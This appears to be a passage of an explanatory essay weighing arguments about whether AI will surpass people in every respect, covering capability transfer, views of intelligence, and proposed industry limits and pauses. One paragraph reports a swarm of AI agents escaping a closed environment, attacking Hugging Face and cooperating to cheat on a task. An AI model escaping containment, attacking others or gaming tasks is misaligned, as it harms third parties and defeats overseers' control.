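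Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not extend to everything people do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. The acceleration requires only the narrow ones, so AI could become far better at programming and mathematics while improving slowly at messier work, perhaps because it lacks data for that work. The researchers consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. However, a narrow system might also discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help it with everything else.

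### Does the Riemann proof tell us about other fields?

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects the ability behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to carry over to almost every field. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* and Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* report his argument. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 began to do very well on a mathematics competition for teenagers. Wang says that the competition's hardest problems demanded more raw intelligence than everyday engineering or business tasks, so for those tasks AI mainly lacked knowledge, context and the ability to act. Over the next two years, researchers supplied much of this, and AI came close to mastering programming.

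Wang then applies the same reasoning to the Riemann hypothesis, which he considers harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other field, including AI research. So he thinks AI no longer needs more intelligence to outperform the best people in every field, only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

The history of programming gives this argument some support. But Wang assumes that we can rank all problems by a single kind of difficulty, so that anyone who can solve the hardest problems can solve the rest once they know the field. This isn't true of people, since a great mathematician may be a poor judge of character, and learning more about people may not help. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

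The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky takes a position between these two. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, and warns that this includes making better AI. A program can try millions of proofs and learn from the ones that pass the checker, or try many changes to a training method and measure the results. It can't learn to plan weddings this way, because it can't plan a million of them and find out how the guests felt.

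The evidence fits Yudkowsky's view better than Wang's, though not perfectly. AI has made its fastest gains in mathematics, programming and games with fixed rules. Yet GPT-6 reportedly still fails some debugging tasks, even though anyone can check whether a program works. These failures suggest that success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the next, even in fields with clear tests, although GPT-6 is not the model behind the proof.

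Law is harder to test, and the available results, such as GPT-5's trouble with legal distinctions, come from older models. To find out whether ability transfers, researchers would have to give the model that produced the proof a range of problems whose solutions only people can judge, and compare it with experts.

The hurdles on Wang's list also differ in how much they favour people. Experiments take time, as Kelly emphasizes. Thinking harder can't speed up a cell's metabolism, and a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years. Experiments can therefore slow AI down, but they don't keep people ahead of it, because human scientists have to wait for the results too. Know-how favours people, at least for now, because much of what an experienced nurse or plumber knows has never been written down.

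### One scale or many?

Kelly mainly argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different things. He therefore considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue similarly that any overall score depends on arbitrary weights. In this made-up example, the person comes out ahead if all three skills count equally, but the AI comes out ahead if mathematics counts twice:

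| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 100 |
| Understanding a scene | 90 | 70 |
| Handling objects | 90 | 40 |
| Average, equal weights | 77 | 70 |
| Average, mathematics counted twice | 70 | 78 |

This is a good reason to distrust claims that AI is generally smarter or less smart than people, but it doesn't refute the claim that AI could exceed people in every respect. If the AI scored 100, 95 and 95, it would be ahead however the scores were weighted, so the comparison wouldn't require a single scale.

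For that reason, Kelly also needs his argument about trade-offs. He says that engineers can't optimize everything at once, so a mind that does everything will be worse at each task than a specialist. That is true of machines with the same resources. A pocketknife has a worse saw than a carpenter's saw of the same price. But a brain runs on about 20 watts, and a company can give an AI system millions of times as much power. A general system can also use specialists, as when a language model runs a chess program instead of working out the moves itself. We might disagree about whether the combination is one mind, but it would still beat us at chess.

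Kelly also asks why people couldn't already be at or near the maximum of intelligence. Chess and Go programs have shown that we weren't at the maximum in those games. Evolution selected for survival rather than skill at law or mathematics, so it would be surprising if it had reached the limit in every other skill.

### Superhuman and subhuman at once

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", their term for one that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities and sometimes makes errors few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems. Schneider points out that engineers would have to make today's chatbots worse at some things and better at others to match an ordinary person. AI may therefore never go through a humanlike stage, and anyone waiting for that stage as a warning of superintelligence could miss the arrival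 of superintelligence.

Image classifiers show how much machine abilities can differ from human ones. A change to a picture too small for people to see can make a classifier mislabel it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the pictures that people can't see. Critics took the mislabeling as proof that classifiers don't understand what they label, but people have weaknesses too, such as optical illusions, and we don't usually conclude from them that people lack intelligence.

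The two philosophers predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as brains and AI systems work differently. If so, AI might surpass people at most cognitive tasks but not all. Their prediction is plausible, but a difference in design doesn't guarantee that each side stays ahead at something. Calculators work very differently from brains, yet people have no advantage at multiplying large numbers. Some gaps between people and AI that looked like signs of a strange intelligence have also narrowed quickly, such as the gap on BabyVision's picture puzzles for children.

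In a 2020 paper, the psychologist Tom Griffiths gave a reason to expect people and AI to have different strengths. He argued that three limits shaped human intelligence. People live for a short time, so they have to learn from little data. Each person has only one brain, so people find ways to save effort, such as breaking a large problem into smaller ones. And people can't copy what they know into someone else's head, so they rely on language and teaching.

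Machines can learn from far more data than people can, and pass on information far faster. A child may hear about 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3 on some 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, according to one 2019 estimate. At that rate, a person would have to talk non-stop for more than six years to pass on one gigabyte, which a computer can copy in seconds.

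Griffiths explains why people became good at learning from a few examples and why AI companies could do without this skill for a long time. The argument doesn't show that machines can't acquire it, and GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the median person. Human limits are hard to remove, whereas engineers can tighten the limits on machines when they have a reason to.

### People together, and people with bodies

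Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence belongs mainly to groups. Scientists rely on shared methods, institutions and the work of earlier generations, and even language is a joint achievement. On this view, AI would have to outperform all mathematicians working together, not just the best one.

That is a higher standard than most tests use, and a fair one if "people" means humanity. But Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also say that AI systems process information in isolation and don't cooperate, which is no longer true. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents organized itself in the summer of 2026 to escape a closed environment and attack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents cooperated to cheat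 on a task, which no one wanted them to do.

Their point about language is harder to answer. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but only a few hundred appear regularly on the internet. A fluent speaker of an unwritten language will understand a joke in it better than any model can. Understanding a joke is a cognitive task, so people are clearly still ahead here. Researchers could close the gap by recording enough conversations, if the speakers agreed and someone paid for the work. Many of the remaining exceptions may also be tasks that AI could do in principle but that no company finds worth the trouble.

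Bodies raise a similar problem. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger argue that touch, movement and shared attention in infancy provide a basis for later abstract thought. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a system can reason very abstractly without a childhood. But if the claim covers everything people do, AI also has to exceed them at physical tasks such as carrying a sleeping toddler upstairs without waking her, and success in mathematics is very weak evidence that it will.

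### Two mathematical arguments against human-like AI

In a 2024 paper, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that nobody can create human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour. They imagine an engineer with perfect data and any learning method she likes. She must find a program of limited length that responds to situations as people do, but it only has to do slightly better than chance.

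The program has to be short because it can't list a response to every situation. If a conversation has just two options at each of 300 steps, it can develop in 2^300 ways, or about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that finding a suitable short program is "intractable", meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. They show that a fast method for the engineer's task would also solve a problem that computer scientists strongly believe has no fast solution.

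Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. Roughly, it assumes that human behaviour could follow any pattern, including ones as hard to learn as a good secret code. Real behaviour is much more regular. Children learn to behave like the people around them, with some help from evolution. Guerzhoy says that a valid proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and consider which patterns a particular learning system can learn easily.

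His reply is convincing. And even a valid proof would rule out only one way to build one kind of AI. KataGo learned to beat people at Go by playing against itself, without learning to play as they do.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they argue that human intelligence is a complex system, like a rainforest or the climate, whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that is hard to predict. They say we lack the mathematics to model such systems in general, so we can't model human intelligence.

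The post replies that people often build things they can't model, such as the internet and the world economy. A commenter objects that this misses the point. The commenter takes Landgrebe and Smith to believe that a trained system works only if its training data are representative of the inputs it will receive later. On this reading, human behaviour keeps changing and has no fixed pattern to sample from, so no data could be representative, however well we understood the system.

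This version of the argument is better, because new situations do cause trouble for trained systems. But it would also apply to people. Nobody has representative data about next year's economy, and human experts often predict it badly. To surpass people, AI only has to cope with surprises better than we do, which doesn't require predicting complex systems perfectly or imitating a human mind. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that an exact copy of human intelligence is out of reach, but that claim is much weaker than the one in their title.

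### Tasks that need a person

AI can't take over some things that people do, however capable it becomes, because their value depends partly on who does them. If a neighbour breaks your window, you want an apology from him, and a more eloquent one from a machine won't do. A widow may prefer her brother-in-law's clumsy speech at the funeral to a beautiful one by someone who never met her husband.

Other cases depend on preferences, which can change. A phone can beat any human chess player, but people still watch humans play because they care about the contest and the players. Some patients want a human doctor to give them bad news. Their grandchildren might not mind hearing such news from a machine, or might even prefer it.

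If we count roles that only a particular person can fill, the claim that AI will surpass people at everything they do is false almost by definition. For example, no machine can be the woman who raised you. This limit is real but doesn't reflect AI's abilities, so AI Impacts is sensible to ignore it in its surveys.

However, leaving these roles out turns the claim that AI will surpass us "in every respect" into a claim about skills. A machine could give better advice than any friend without being a better friend, and caring for friends, keeping promises and raising children are among the most important things people do.

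### Choosing not to build it

Even if AI could exceed people in every respect, people might decide not to let it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on common limits on AI development and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

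Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If it gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit could forbid training a model whose perplexity on an agreed set of texts is below a certain value.

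Such a limit would be fairly easy to measure, but it wouldn't keep a model's abilities constant. GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score rose sharply without retraining once it could keep its earlier reasoning. Pachocki seems aware of this, since he also wants to use other measurements. He hasn't said what the first limit should be or when it should start.

Anthropic had raised the idea of a pause in June. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, describes the company as urging an industry-wide pause, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a call for a global mechanism that would let companies verify a pause. Calling for the mechanism is a smaller commitment, because a company can support it without agreeing to pause.

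Support for limits extends beyond the companies. *Peste 850 de oameni de știință cer interzicerea dezvoltării superinteligenţei artificiale*, a Romanian news report, describes a 2025 statement by more than 850 public figures, including Geoffrey Hinton. They want to ban the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that people can build and control it safely. Business Today reports that Wang also rejects the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, calling it lazy thinking. The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving': Meta AI chief warns 2027 could change humanity's future* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is inevitable, but this appears to be the view he was criticizing, since he goes on to reject a "handover" of society to AI.

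No binding agreement exists so far. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman wants to build on the White House accord that six companies signed in September, but the accord isn't legally enforceable. President Trump opposes broad restrictions. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, since each company and country has reason to fear that a rival will carry on. Local opposition may have had more effect than the companies' statements. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

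A limit would also have to last a long time to keep AI from surpassing people within the century. If it had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 13% chance of lasting 100 years (0.98^100). Most current proposals aren't meant to last that long. Pachocki wants limits until monitoring reaches a certain milestone, and the 2025 statement would allow superintelligence once its conditions are met. Such limits could delay superintelligence by years or decades, but they would prevent it only if people never met the conditions or if they kept the limits anyway.
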